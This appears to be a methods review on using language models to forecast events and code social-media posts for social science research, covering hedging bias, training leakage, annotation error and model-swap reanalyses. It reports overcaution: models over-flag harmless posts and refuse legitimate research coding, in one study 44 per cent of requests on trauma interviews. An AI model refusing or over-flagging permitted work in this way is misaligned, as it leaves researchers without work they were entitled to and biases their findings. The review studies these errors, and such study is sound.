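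How developers test models may contribute to poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

### What hedging does to a regression

Suppose a model moves every probability halfway to 0.5, so that

f = 0.5 + 0.5(p − 0.5)

where p is the true probability. A political scientist uses the forecasts to study why governments fall. Each extra percentage point of unemployment raises the true chance by 4 points, but the forecast rises by only 2. The regression slope is half its true size because the hedged forecast is the outcome.

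Suppose an economist uses the same forecasts as a predictor in a study of how political risk affects investment. Each 10-point rise in the true chance that the government falls cuts investment by 3 per cent. In the forecasts, that rise appears as only 5 points, so the economist attributes the 3 per cent drop to a 5-point rise and estimates that a 10-point rise cuts investment by 6 per cent, twice the true effect.

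If hedging multiplies each forecast's distance from 0.5 by a factor k below 1, a true slope b becomes kb when the forecast is the outcome and b/k when it is the predictor. Because this only rescales the variable, the correlation and the t-statistic stay the same, so the researcher can't detect the distortion from the regression output. Overconfident forecasts, with k above 1, have the opposite effects. A constant lean towards "yes" changes the intercept but not the slope.

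Random error in a predictor makes its slope too small, so it can partly cancel the effect of hedging. With k = 0.5, the slope would be exactly right if random error accounted for half the variance of the forecasts, but the researcher would have no reason to expect that proportion.

Hedging is more dangerous when it is unequal across topics. If a model hedges about armed conflict but not about elections, it might forecast 0.7 for a conflict event and 0.9 for an election event when the true probability of both is 0.9. A researcher would then find a difference of 20 percentage points where there is none. Dividing all the forecasts by one correction factor would not remove this differential error.

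Researchers can estimate how much a model hedges by regressing the outcomes of resolved questions, coded 0 or 1, on its forecasts. Without random error, a slope of 1 means no hedging, and a slope of 2 means that the forecasts are half as far from 0.5 as they should be. Researchers can then multiply each forecast's distance from 0.5 by the slope, using a separate slope for each topic if they have enough data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a more flexible correction that takes the text of the question into account and that outperformed training a model specifically for forecasting.

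### When the answer is in the training data

This check fails if the model's training data already contain the outcomes. A model that has read that a government fell in March can assign a high probability to it falling that spring, and so appear to forecast very well. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call this training leakage. They show that it biases a performance estimate when the texts in the researcher's sample are more likely than others to be in the training data and the model does better on texts it has seen. The training data here include all pretraining and post-training data.

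Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and asked it to predict whether each would pass the House and the Senate. Its predictions were correct for 91.2 per cent of the bills in the House and 92.5 per cent in the Senate. Answering "no" every time would have been more accurate, at 92.6 and 94.0 per cent, because only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 per cent the Senate.

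Their second test gives better evidence of leakage. Given the first half of each text, GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions and 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word. A model that completes a text exactly was almost certainly trained on it, though not necessarily on the outcome, and a model can also benefit from training texts that it cannot reproduce.

Telling the model to ignore later information did not solve the problem. GPT-4o still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, and the number of headlines it completed exactly rose to 73. In an earlier study that Ludwig and colleagues describe, Llama 2 predicted companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019, and mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

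Leakage, where a model's training data includes the outcome of the event it is forecasting, can hide hedging. Suppose an event had a true chance of 0.7 and happened, and leakage would raise the model's unhedged forecast to 0.95. If hedging halves the distance from 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.725, close to the true chance. For a new event with the same true chance and no leakage, the same hedging would turn a correct forecast of 0.7 into 0.6. A researcher who tested the model only on old events would see little sign of hedging and would not correct for it.

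The safest remedy is to use a model with published weights and test it only on events and documents that postdate the weights' release. Confidential records that were never in a public collection can also work. If the goal is to describe a known collection of texts, Ludwig and colleagues show that a random sample from it avoids the bias, because the draw is unrelated to what the developer collected. Such a sample doesn't support conclusions about future events.

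A model with search tools can find the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Halawi and colleagues therefore limited the articles for each question to those published before a simulated forecast date. They also avoided spacing these dates according to when the question resolved, because the spacing could have revealed that a question closed early, and such questions have often resolved as "yes".

Leakage does not seem to explain the success at predicting experimental results. The later version of the Hewitt study found that correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cut-off.

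## Coding hateful and political posts: caution, over-flagging and refusals

A researcher can eventually check a model's forecast against events, but can find the errors in its coding of 100,000 posts only by having people code some of the same posts. Coding is also by far the most common use of models in the journals that Desai and colleagues examined.

Post-training could make a model label too few posts as hateful, if it has learned to avoid harsh judgments, or too many, if it has learned to catch all harmful content. Early on, researchers worried about over-flagging. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), for example, tested three chat models for excessive sensitivity to implicit hate speech.

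### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found both errors. Three open, instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter models (Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct) coded tweets that people had already labelled. The six tasks covered hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, with 280 to 860 tweets per task.

Two rates describe the errors on the harmful categories. The false benign rate (FBR) is the share of harmful tweets that the model labels harmless. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of harmless tweets that the model labels harmful. Both rates use human labels as the standard for what counts as harmful.

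| Task | Model | FBR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Kotte uses "leniency bias" for a high FBR with a low FAR, and "overcorrection" for the reverse. Zephyr was extremely lenient on offensive language, missing almost three-quarters of the offensive tweets. Mistral overcorrected on hate speech, flagging most of the tweets that people had judged harmless.

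The table shows overcorrection by Mistral and Qwen only for hate speech, although Kotte treats it as a trait of both models. On offensive language, the share of harmful tweets that each model missed was larger than the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged, which suggests leniency by Kotte's criterion. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model that over-flags or under-flags one category will do the same with a related one.

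The prompts may also have contributed, because they named the categories without defining them. If the human coders used a narrow definition of hate speech, a model with a broader one would raise many false alarms even if it were not overly cautious.

### When two large errors cancel

Researchers usually want the share of hateful posts in a collection. If p is the true share, the model's labels give

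estimated prevalence = p(1 − FBR) + (1 − p)FAR

The first term is the share of posts that the model correctly flags as hateful, and the second is the share that it flags wrongly. In Kotte's sample, people labelled 43 per cent of the tweets hateful. For Mistral, the formula gives 0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604 = 0.75, so the model would label 75 per cent of them hateful.

For Zephyr, the formula gives 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43, which matches the true share of hateful tweets. Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed 68 of them and wrongly flagged 68 others, so the errors cancelled out in the total. A researcher who checked only the total would not see that 136 labels were wrong, or that almost a third of the tweets Zephyr called hateful were not.

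The errors cancel only when the true share is close to 43 per cent. The formula is equivalent to FAR + p(1 − FBR − FAR), which for Zephyr is 0.239 + 0.445p. Each extra percentage point of real hate speech therefore adds less than half a point to the estimate. The table shows the two models' expected estimates for other collections, assuming their error rates stay the same.

| True share of hateful posts | Zephyr's estimate | Mistral's estimate |
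|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 26% | 62% |
| 23% | 34% | 68% |
| 43% | 43% | 75% |
| 63% | 52% | 82% |

Suppose the true share of hate speech falls from 43 per cent one year to 23 per cent the next. Zephyr's labels would show a fall from 43 to 34 per cent, so a near-halving would look like a modest decline. A 20-point difference between two groups of users would shrink in the same way, to 9 points with Zephyr and 7 with Mistral.

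The first row is realistic. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) used a Twitter collection in which 5.8 per cent of posts were hateful. At Zephyr's error rates, about 85 per cent of the posts flagged in such a collection would be false alarms.

Error rates can also differ between groups, which can create a gap where none exists. Dialect is one possible cause. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers put tweets in African-American English into categories such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English, and their false alarm rate was higher for the African-American English tweets. This error would bias the main result of a study of which communities post more hate speech.

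Kotte recommends having people code 50 to 100 posts, sampled from every category, before using a model on the rest. With 50 harmless posts in the sample, a false alarm rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. That estimate is precise enough to reveal Mistral's problem, but far too rough to show whether the rate differs between two groups.

### Neutral labels for partisan posts

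People coded 67.5 per cent of the 280 tweets on abortion as against it, 16.4 per cent as in favour and 16.1 per cent as taking neither side. All three models coded far fewer tweets as against abortion and too many as taking neither side. Kotte calls this error neutrality bias.

Kotte tried four prompts. The neutral prompt was only a request for a label. The safety prompt described the model as deeply committed to safety and fairness, and as being evaluated for alignment with human values. The depersonalised prompt described it as a deterministic classification function, and the reasoning prompt let it reason briefly before answering. The table gives each model's estimates in per cent.

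| Prompt | Against abortion: Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen | Hateful: Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Neutral | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 | 40.4 | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Depersonalised | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 36.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

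Changing only the prompt could move the share of tweets that Mistral coded as opposing abortion from little more than a third to a majority. No prompt produced a share within 13 points of the human figure.

Prompting Zephyr to reason before coding tweets for hate speech reduced the share of hateful tweets it missed from 31.6 to 20.2 per cent. The prevalence formula implies that its false alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22 per cent. But its estimate of the share of tweets that were hateful became less accurate, rising from 43 to 47 per cent, because the missed tweets and false alarms no longer cancelled out. A researcher who chose the prompt with the most accurate estimate would therefore have got worse labels.

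The safety prompt is a weak test of whether caution causes these errors. If Mistral and Qwen over-flag hate speech because they are cautious, the prompt should make them flag more, but it made all three models flag slightly less. On abortion, it increased Mistral's neutrality bias and slightly reduced Qwen's. The prompt may be a poor way to make a model more cautious.

Lack of ability could also explain part of the neutrality bias. People often express a view on abortion indirectly, through a Bible verse or a slogan, and a small model that doesn't recognise the view would answer "none". The sensitive tasks also weren't always the hardest. Zephyr scored 0.72 on hate speech and 0.60 on sentiment, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every category equally.

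Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, found a similar pattern with more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine that they had collected from the Chinese platform Weibo. Subject experts found most of the posts pro-Russian, but GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral. So did four open models, Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon, when given the same prompt.

Rogers and Zhang then compared this with how often the four models refused to complete stereotypes such as "Why are old women". The models ranked in the same order on both measures. Llama refused most often and labelled the most posts neutral, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. However, two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the models differed much less in their labels than in their refusals. Falcon readily produced offensive stereotypes but labelled nearly as many posts neutral as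 the others did, so safety training is a doubtful explanation for most of the bias.

The expert labels are also open to question. The experts corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of coding the posts from scratch. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. One post that the experts moved from neutral to pro-Russian reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts read such a post as part of a propaganda campaign, but neutral is a reasonable label for a model given only the post and this definition.

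### Larger models, and the missing matched pairs

Kotte's audit is a single-author model swap, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* is a workshop paper about small models. The three models differ in training data as well as post-training, and Kotte does not claim to have isolated the cause. But Zephyr's developers built it on an early Mistral base model, so it probably shares much of its pretraining with Mistral-Instruct, yet the two made opposite errors on hate speech. This suggests that post-training caused the difference, although the two base versions were not identical and Kotte tested neither.

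Using a larger model does not seem to solve the problem on its own. Casanova and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models on five datasets of toxic posts. When the prompt gave only the name of the category, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters was right 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

The definition in the prompt had a larger effect on how much the models flagged. Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave the models definitions from other datasets. The models under-flagged posts by 7 to 12 percentage points with narrow definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, and over-flagged by 9 to 13 points with broad ones. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so it could not be used to detect a wrong definition. Much of the apparent leniency or overcorrection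 could therefore come from a mismatch between the model's definition of toxicity and the codebook's.

A better prompt fixes only part of this mismatch. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected 34.8 per cent of the errors that models made when given only the category name. They corrected only 20.8 per cent of the errors that models had made with a stated confidence above 90 per cent.

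Other evidence suggests that models do lean towards flagging. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open model Solar with about 220,000 human judgments of offensiveness. The models agreed more with annotators who rated posts as more offensive than their fellow annotators did. Alipour and colleagues had predicted this for models that developers tune to discourage offensive content, but a model could also acquire the tendency in pretraining. People also often disagree about the posts that are counted as "false alarms".

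The tendency to over-flag does not extend to plainly harmless text. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 social groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases to make 1.3 million sentences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 rated how hateful each was. For positive sentences without slurs, their average scores were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over-flagging by such models is therefore more likely to affect borderline posts.

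The models disagreed widely when scoring hateful sentences, and the size of the disagreement varied by target. For attacks on "woke people", GPT-4o's average score was 0.46 and Mistral Large's was 0.74. The score at which a model began labelling sentences "hate speech" also depended on the target. For Mistral Large it was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so a study that used the model to compare hostility towards the two groups would apply a different cut-off to each.

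Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, come closest to comparing models by how much safety training they have had. Heavily aligned models coded hate speech correctly 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for "uncensored" models, which have minimal safety training. Assigning a political persona also swayed the uncensored models more. So a researcher who switches to an uncensored model to avoid the caution of ordinary ones may get worse labels. Selvaganapathy and Nasim warn that they compared models as deployed and did not isolate the effect of safety training.

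These studies show that instruction-tuned models make large errors in one direction or the other when coding sensitive posts. None of them compares a base model with its own post-trained version, as Casanova and colleagues call for, so they do not establish how much of the error comes from post-training.

### Refusals as missing data

A model may also refuse to code a post. The posts it refuses are often the most hateful, so the gaps in the data are related to what is being measured. Statisticians call such data missing not at random.

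Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful. The model refuses to code 40 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the other 800, and codes the rest perfectly. If the researcher drops the 120 refused posts, 120 of the remaining 880 are hateful, so the measured rate is 13.6 per cent instead of 20. The measured rate therefore depends on how the researcher handles refusals.

| Treatment of the 120 refusals | Measured rate |
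|---|---|
| Discard them | 13.6% |
| Count them as not hateful | 12.0% |
| Count them as hateful | 24.0% |

Published studies handle refusals differently. Rathje and colleagues, who asked whether posts were offensive, discarded data that triggered a content filter, according to Desai and colleagues. In another study, researchers kept asking the model until it gave a number. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) classified every meme that the model refused on content-policy grounds as hateful. In the example, that rule would misclassify a third of the refusals.

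Asking again after a refusal fills in the missing label but may hide the problem. If a model refuses to label a post nine times and complies on the tenth, that label looks like any other in the dataset. Nobody knows whether it is as accurate as the labels for posts that the model coded on the first try.

Discarding refusals is sometimes harmless. Desai and colleagues mention one study that showed its results did not depend on them, and another whose analysis suggested that the model refused when a text gave no clear signal. But refusals can also distort a comparison. Suppose a second group of 1,000 posts also contains 200 hateful ones, but these contain fewer slurs, so the model refuses only 10 per cent of them. After refusals are discarded, the measured rate of hateful posts is 19.1 per cent, against 13.6 per cent in the first group. It is realistic to link refusals to slurs, since Fasching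 and Lelkes report that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained them.

Refusals can remove a large part of a dataset. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two small Llama models identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence (*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*). On average, the models refused 44 per cent of requests, although many of the prompts identified the work as research. The refusals were usually over descriptions of violence, but the models also often refused passages about sex or race, which were central to the original study. They almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult.

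The usual validation would not have revealed this. Across 118 runs, the share of refusals had almost no correlation with how well the models' themes matched those of human coders. The best runs found all 11 of the human coders' final themes because each theme came up often enough in the passages the models did process. That repetition would not have protected a study that counted how often the men described violence.

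There is evidence on refusals, though not on coding errors, from successive training stages of the same model. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. On 29 questions about sensitive topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence, Olmo 3 32B refused 9.3 per cent of the time after instruction tuning, 18.6 per cent after preference optimisation and 35.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The base models hardly ever refused. Answering a survey question is a different task from coding a post, but a model that has learned to avoid a topic in one task is likely to avoid it in the other.

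Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5 was hardly more likely to refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones, so a researcher who uses a recent commercial model may lose few posts. The rate also depends on the data. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language and found refusal rates from about 3 to 32 per cent, with the highest on a dataset that names many social groups.

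Unlike wrong labels, refusals are visible to the researcher. In the example with 1,000 posts, the true rate of hateful posts lies between 12 per cent (if all the refused posts are harmless) and 24 per cent (if all of them are hateful), provided that the other labels are right. Having people code the 120 refused posts would remove this uncertainty.

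## Re-running published studies with a different annotating model

An error that barely affects a count of hateful posts can still ruin a comparison between two parties' supporters. To find out how much this matters, researchers have repeated the analyses of published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from several models in turn.

### How accurate labels can give a wrong estimate

Write Y for a text's correct label, Ŷ for the model's label and e = Ŷ − Y for the error. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, consider a regression with Ŷ as the outcome, fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard method. Its estimates are unbiased only if the error averages zero at every combination of values of the predictors X:

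E[e | X] = 0

A constant average error changes only a regression's intercept. The slopes, which usually matter most, are biased when the average error rises or falls with a predictor.

With yes-or-no labels, a model's errors can shrink the measured difference between groups even if its error rates are the same for every group. For example, Zephyr's errors shrank a 20-point difference in hate speech to 9 points. If the error rates differ between groups, the measured difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

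Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated drug study. An annotator reads the records of 10,000 patients and notes whether each had an adverse event, such as a rash. About half the patients received a new antibiotic and the rest a comparison drug. The new drug's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale of logistic regression, so it multiplies the odds of an adverse event by 2.7.

One annotator has a 15 per cent chance of getting any given record wrong. Another misses 25 per cent of the adverse events in the new-drug group and 1 per cent in the comparison group. A third misses 3 per cent in the new-drug group and 30 per cent in the comparison group. The middle columns of the table follow from these error rates.

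| Annotator | Accuracy | Events recorded, new drug | Events recorded, comparison drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses events mainly in the new-drug group | about 94% | 38% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Misses events mainly in the comparison group | about 94% | 49% | 21% | 1.43 |

A researcher who compared the annotators on a validation sample would choose one of the two that are right 94 per cent of the time. Depending on that choice, the researcher would report either that the drug raises the odds of an adverse event by less than 50 per cent or that it more than quadruples them.

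Random errors also distorted the estimate in the simulation. With the 85 per cent annotator, they shrank the estimated effect by more than a third, leaving it nearly as far from the true value as 1.43 is. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to make their point, so the simulation cannot show how often real models make errors like these.

Scores on public benchmarks do not show which questions a model gets wrong either. Two models that both get 70 per cent right may fail on entirely different questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, models that each scored above 60 per cent gave different answers to between 16 and 38 per cent of the questions.

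### Essays, television news and tweets

Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies with eight models. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the children's argumentative essays, and their scores showed that the programme improved social studies essays by an effect size of 0.44. When models scored the same essays with the same rubric, every model's scores showed a significant improvement, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. For science essays, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

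All eight models' scores showed a smaller effect on the social studies essays than the human raters' scores did. Scoring errors unrelated to the programme could explain much of this. If the effect is in standard deviations, such errors widen the spread of scores and shrink the effect in proportion to the model's correlation with the human scores. The highest correlation, 0.73 for gpt-oss-120B, would reduce the human raters' effect of 0.44 to 0.32. But Gemma's scores showed the largest effect of the eight models with a correlation of only 0.65, and if these errors were the only problem, the largest effect should have come from gpt-oss-120B. Some models' errors must therefore have depended on which children had taken part in the programme.

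In the other study, Rozenas and Stukal argued that Russia's largest state-owned television network credits Russian officials with good economic news and blames foreigners or world markets for bad economic news. Crowd workers had coded who was held responsible in each news fragment, and the probability that officials appeared was 0.24 higher in good news than in bad. Two gpt-oss models reproduced this result. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it, so a researcher using either would have concluded that state television tends to blame the government's own officials.

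Gemma had come closest to the human estimate in the literacy trial, so a model's success in one study is a poor guide to its success in another. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B gave different labels to half the Russian news fragments, the rate expected if each had chosen between two labels at random. This much disagreement suggests that the coding question was unclear, and the original figure of 0.24 may also depend partly on how the crowd workers interpreted it.

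Different models can also produce the same wrong result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded as civil or uncivil. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats' after accounting for chamber and gender. The coefficient was positive with all ten combinations of model and prompt, and statistically significant with eight. Re-running the analysis with another of these models would have reproduced the wrong sign, so although a swap can show that a finding is fragile, agreement between models does not confirm it.

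The same tests on two other datasets gave milder results. In a study of negative campaign advertisements, the best models came close to the human estimate and others overstated it. In a study of political threats in news articles, GPT-5.5 with worked examples in the prompt nearly matched the human trend over time, while some Mistral and Llama versions exaggerated it.

### Fourteen studies and fifteen models

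Single reanalyses may attract attention because their results are dramatic, so a broader sample is useful. Eddie Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu used 15 models to re-annotate the data of 14 recent papers from leading political science journals. Yang (2025) reports in a summary that the models' labels agreed poorly with the original ones and only moderately with each other. Regression coefficients varied greatly between models, which often changed a study's conclusions. Adding a few coded examples to the prompt made the labels only marginally more reliable, and changing the prompt's format had a small effect.

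Poor agreement with the original labels does not always mean the models were wrong. Some of those labels came from earlier machine-learning classifiers, which also make mistakes. The models also agreed more with the original labels on tasks where they agreed more with each other, which suggests that some tasks are harder for every kind of coder.

Some measurements stay consistent when the annotating model is changed. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) measured where parties stand on six dimensions, such as immigration and the environment. Its estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys, and the results stayed consistent when the researchers switched to DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. Parties differ a lot on these dimensions, so small errors are unlikely to change their order. Even with a high correlation, though,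 the estimated distance between two parties can be wrong, just as forecasts of experimental results can be wrong in scale.

### Scoring jobs for exposure to AI

Economists who study how AI affects employment often need a score for how much of each occupation AI could do. They commonly have a language model judge, task by task, whether AI could do the work or speed it up. They then use the scores as a predictor of wages or employment, usually with no human answer key to check them against.

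In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied the most widely used scoring rules with three frontier models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 per cent. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, a summary from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, puts the share of occupations rated highly exposed at 14 to 51 per cent, though it counts four models rather than three.

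Yin and colleagues then used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed workers or places. The coefficient for individuals varied in size by a factor of 2.4 between models. The coefficient for counties was significantly negative with one model and positive but insignificant with another.

If one model's scores were just a multiple of another's, the coefficients would differ in size but keep the same sign and significance. The change of sign for counties therefore means the models also disagree about which jobs are exposed. The change matters less than it seems to, though, because an insignificant positive estimate may be statistically compatible with a small negative effect.

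Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because the technology under study is also used to make the measurement. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that they recommend that any study using such scores include results from several models. Readers could then see how far the models disagree, but they would need an outside standard to judge which of them is right.

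### Do people agree any better?

These reanalyses mostly treat the original labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. When a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both answers. Comparing the model with a single human label cannot distinguish these possibilities, so Nakamura et al. also compared people with each other.

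The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each task. They and 13 models coded the texts using the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases with each other, because the models could not have taken part. In a separate test, 165 crowd workers coded 20 texts each.

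The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when some categories are rare. In one of the 14 tasks, pairs of people gave the same label 90 per cent of the time, but α was only 0.37, because nearly all the texts belonged to one category and coders who guessed would also have agreed often.

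The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the rest.

| Tasks | α among people | α between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models' apparent advantage over people on the harder tasks is partly a result of grouping the tasks by human agreement. With 100 texts, measured agreement depends partly on luck, so the human figure is probably too low in the bottom row and too high in the top one. Over all 14 tasks, α averages 0.45 among people, and for the 12 newer models the average must lie between 0.38 and 0.54. This supports the claim that recent models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other.

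Human and model disagreements also tended to occur on the same texts. On tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched a person's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66 per cent when those two disagreed. When subject experts coded 20 texts from each of two studies, they agreed with each other on 93 per cent of labels for the texts the models agreed on most, and on 60 per cent for the texts the models agreed on least.

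Unclear instructions caused part of the disagreement. One task was to decide whether advisers in a Cold War crisis were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote a more detailed codebook for it, agreement among human annotators (α) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached similar levels. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

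The models agreed with the three researchers more than crowd workers did, which is a reason not to judge a model against crowd labels. The Russian television study used crowd labels.

The human benchmark in this study is modest because it comes from three people working in isolation. Trained coding teams usually practise together and settle disputes before they start, so they would probably agree more often. The researchers also drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, which could have made the wording suit models. They therefore repeated the comparison on three more studies with the original codebooks. In one of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders at about 0.44, compared with 0.45 among the coders. Weaker models did not always do as well.

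### How equal agreement can hide a false difference

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders, but a model can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still produce a different regression result.

Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, of which 200 are clearly uncivil, 600 clearly civil and 200 borderline. People label a borderline post uncivil half the time, whichever party wrote it. Model 1 labels every borderline post from party A uncivil and every one from party B civil, and Model 2 does the reverse.

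| Coder | Party A uncivil | Party B uncivil | Difference | Agreement with another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 30% | 0 | 90% |
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% | +20 points | 90% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 40% | −20 points | 90% |

Everyone agrees on the clear posts, and on a borderline post any coder has an even chance of matching a person. The models therefore pass both of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, because they agree with people equally often and the disputes fall on the same texts. Yet their labels show large differences between the parties, in opposite directions, where human labels show none. A model with a milder lean might label 60 per cent of party A's borderline posts uncivil and 40 per cent of party B's. It would also agree with people 90 per cent of the time, and it would produce a false difference of 4 points.

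People have political leanings too, and a human coder might resolve borderline cases the same way. But a project with several coders will often include people with different leanings, which partly cancel out. If one model codes the whole collection, its lean shifts the labels of all borderline texts in the same direction.

The tests on 100 texts per study would have missed most errors of this kind. With 50 texts from each party, they would reliably detect only a false difference of about 18 points or more. Detecting the 4-point difference would take about 1,000 human-coded posts from each party.

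Both patterns appear together in real data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera paired the best model versions and counted the congressional tweets that at least one model in each pair got wrong. On average, both models got 52 per cent of these tweets wrong, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. In the study of political threats, the overlap was 63 per cent, against 12 per cent expected by chance. The models therefore got many of the same texts wrong, as Nakamura and colleagues would predict, and on the tweets they also all reversed the human result.

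The example differs slightly from this situation, because the best model missed 47 per cent of the uncivil tweets, and with only one set of human labels we can't tell whether another person would have done better. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera raise a similar problem with earlier research that compared several models with one pool of human coders. A fair test would compare several models with several pools of coders, and run the regression separately on each pool's labels. If human teams also produced coefficients with different signs, the problem would lie mainly in the concept or the codebook.

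### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting "ambiguity-aware bounds" when some texts have no single correct label. These bounds are the lowest and highest results that any defensible set of labels could produce. The usual methods for correcting a model's errors with human labels instead assume that each text has one correct label.

As with refused posts, counting every ambiguous post as civil gives the lowest percentage, and counting every one as uncivil gives the highest. In the example with two parties, each party's share lies between 20 and 40 per cent, so the difference between them lies between −20 and +20 points. This range includes the answers of the people and of both models.

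For a regression, the method uses the fact that an ordinary least squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes:

β = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ

The weights depend only on the predictors, so changing a text's label from 0 to 1 changes the coefficient by that text's weight. To find the highest possible coefficient, the researcher gives the label 1 to every ambiguous text with a positive weight and 0 to every ambiguous text with a negative one. Swapping these labels gives the lowest possible coefficient.

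Checking 100,000 texts for ambiguity by hand is impractical, so the method uses disagreement between models as a first guess and corrects it with a random sample that people have read. Suppose model disagreement marks 90 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous. People read a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 12 ambiguous texts, but model disagreement had marked only 9 in that sample, which is 3 too few. Each sampled text represents ten in the collection, so the corrected estimate is 90 + 10 × 3 = 120 ambiguous texts.

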